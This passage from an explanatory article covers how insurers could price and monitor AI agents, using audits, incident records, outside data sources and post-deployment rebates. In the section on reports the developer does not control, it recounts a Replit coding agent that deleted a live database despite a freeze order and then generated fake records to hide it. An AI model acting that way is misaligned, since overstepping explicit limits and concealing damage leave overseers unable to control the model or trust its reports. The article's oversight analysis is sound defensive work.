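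The method requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, such as Marlpit's refund agent, so that the insurer can compare one trace with another. It doesn't work for a general assistant that can do anything on an employee's computer. The price also depends on the log. If Marlpit named its refund tool as though it only looked up orders, software that sorts actions partly by name might treat a payment as harmless. If Marlpit's own software writes the log, it can leave the payment out.

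### When insurance weakens a promise to pay

A company can also vouch for its product by promising to pay for later harm. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that use AI and rely on staff to catch its mistakes, such as radiology groups and translation agencies. Clients can't see how good the staff are, but a firm can pledge to pay damages for any provable mistake that gets through. A careful firm can afford a larger pledge than a careless one because it expects to pay less often.

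Insurance can blur this difference. Suppose a careful firm has a 2% chance of paying a £100,000 pledge and a careless firm has a 10% chance. Their expected costs are £2,000 and £10,000, a gap of £8,000. If an insurer takes over 60% of the pledge and charges both firms the same premium, the gap falls to £3,200. The share of the gap that survives is:

r + (1 + loading) × (1 − r) × q

Here r is the share of the pledge the firm keeps, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals which kind of firm it is, and the loading is the insurer's markup. If there is no markup, the firm keeps 40% of the pledge, and the audit has a 50% chance of revealing which kind of firm it is, then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the gap is £5,600.

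More insurance lets a firm make a bigger pledge, but Bauer finds that, across a range of contracts, the bigger pledge doesn't make it any easier to tell careful firms from careless ones if the insurer doesn't audit. The £5 million policy behind Marlpit's promises therefore shouldn't reassure the store chain by itself. The chain should ask how much of each loss Marlpit would bear and what the insurer checked.

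Bauer also finds that an insurer acting alone would choose not to audit. If it charges the whole profession one rate, it earns extra from careful firms, and an audit would end that. If it prices only for the firms that make the pledge, an audit costs money and brings in no revenue. (Bauer calls this method experience rating, although it doesn't use each firm's own claims.) The benefits of an audit go to careful firms and their clients, so Bauer suggests a disclosure standard that would let firms pay their insurer for a stated level of checking.

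This is a theoretical result, and Bauer's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In the model, there is one insurer with a fixed pricing rule, and each firm is offered one standard pledge or none. The model leaves out rival insurers, which might audit firms to find the careful ones and offer them a lower price. In cyber insurance, though, competition often led insurers to ask fewer questions, so adding rivals wouldn't necessarily produce more audits.

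### Reports the developer does not control

Incident records can look too good even if nobody hides anything. In Bauer's example, staff catch 838 of every 1,000 AI mistakes and miss 162, but only about 97 of the misses can be proved. If the record contains every catch and only the proven misses, the catch rate appears to be 89.6% (838 of 935) when it is really 83.8%. An insurer can correct this if it knows that 60% of misses can be proved, but it can't learn that percentage from the record.

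AI agents make the problem worse because they often fail silently. Trout and colleagues note that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. They also cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then generated about 4,000 fake records that hid the deletion. An incident report based only on what that agent wrote would have been unreliable.

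Marlpit's insurer could get better information from several outside sources:

- The company that processes the shops' payments can count the refunds and their amounts, though it may not know which ones the rules forbade.
- Shops and their customers can report mistakes directly to the insurer, but only those they notice.
- The model provider can confirm which model Marlpit used, whether its safety filters were on and how often the agent took high-impact actions. It is a less reliable witness to faults in its own model.
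- Employees can report near misses anonymously. Trout and colleagues suggest copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects the privacy of people who report.

Comparing two sources can also show roughly how many incidents both missed. Suppose Marlpit reports 40 wrong refunds and the shops report 30, 15 of which are also on Marlpit's list. Marlpit has reported half of the incidents the shops found. If it also reported half of the others, there were about 80 in total, of which about 25 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, but it assumes that the two lists are independent. If Marlpit reports the cases the shops already know about and hides the rest, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

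Insurers could pool their reports to spot faults that affect many companies. Large cyber insurers formed a group to do this, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose from sharing than cyber insurers do, because their data loses its value quickly and an agent's error rate is less useful to criminals than details of a security breach. But they doubt that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could damage their reputations, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

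### Combining audits with later results

Audits and results after deployment can compensate for each other's weaknesses. An insurer needs a test to price a new agent, and it can use the first year's results to check whether the test was any good.

Suppose Marlpit's audit suggests one wrong refund per 10,000 conversations, but the insurer worries that the true rate is one in 2,000. At 200,000 conversations a year and £40 a refund, the expected annual loss is £800 at the audit's rate and £4,000 at the higher rate. The insurer could base its price on the higher rate and promise to return the £3,200 difference if the payment company's data shows no more than 40 wrong refunds in the year, or one per 5,000 conversations. An agent as good as the audit suggested would make about 20 and almost always meet that target, while the worse agent would make about 100 and almost never meet it. Marlpit would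 therefore gain nothing from tuning its agent to the audit unless the agent also made few wrong refunds in the shops.

The insurer could use the same data to judge the audit firm. If agents that failed 1% of the time in the firm's tests regularly fail 5% of the time in use, the tests may be too easy or the firm too lenient. One bad result wouldn't prove either, because customers may have started asking for something new.

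Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation report before settling a major claim. To support their view that active insurers can reduce losses, they cite the best quarter of large American cyber insurers, which paid out a share of their premiums that averaged 29% lower than the whole market's over eight years. When ransomware surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and luck, higher prices and safer customers could all widen it.

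Evidence about severe and rare harms has to come mostly from audits. An insurer can add some evidence from near misses, which happen more often than disasters. One example is a £50,000 refund that a bank blocked. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to hide, since nobody has lost any money. The insurer could leave promptly reported near misses out of the premium calculation and raise the premium for any that it first hears about from someone else.
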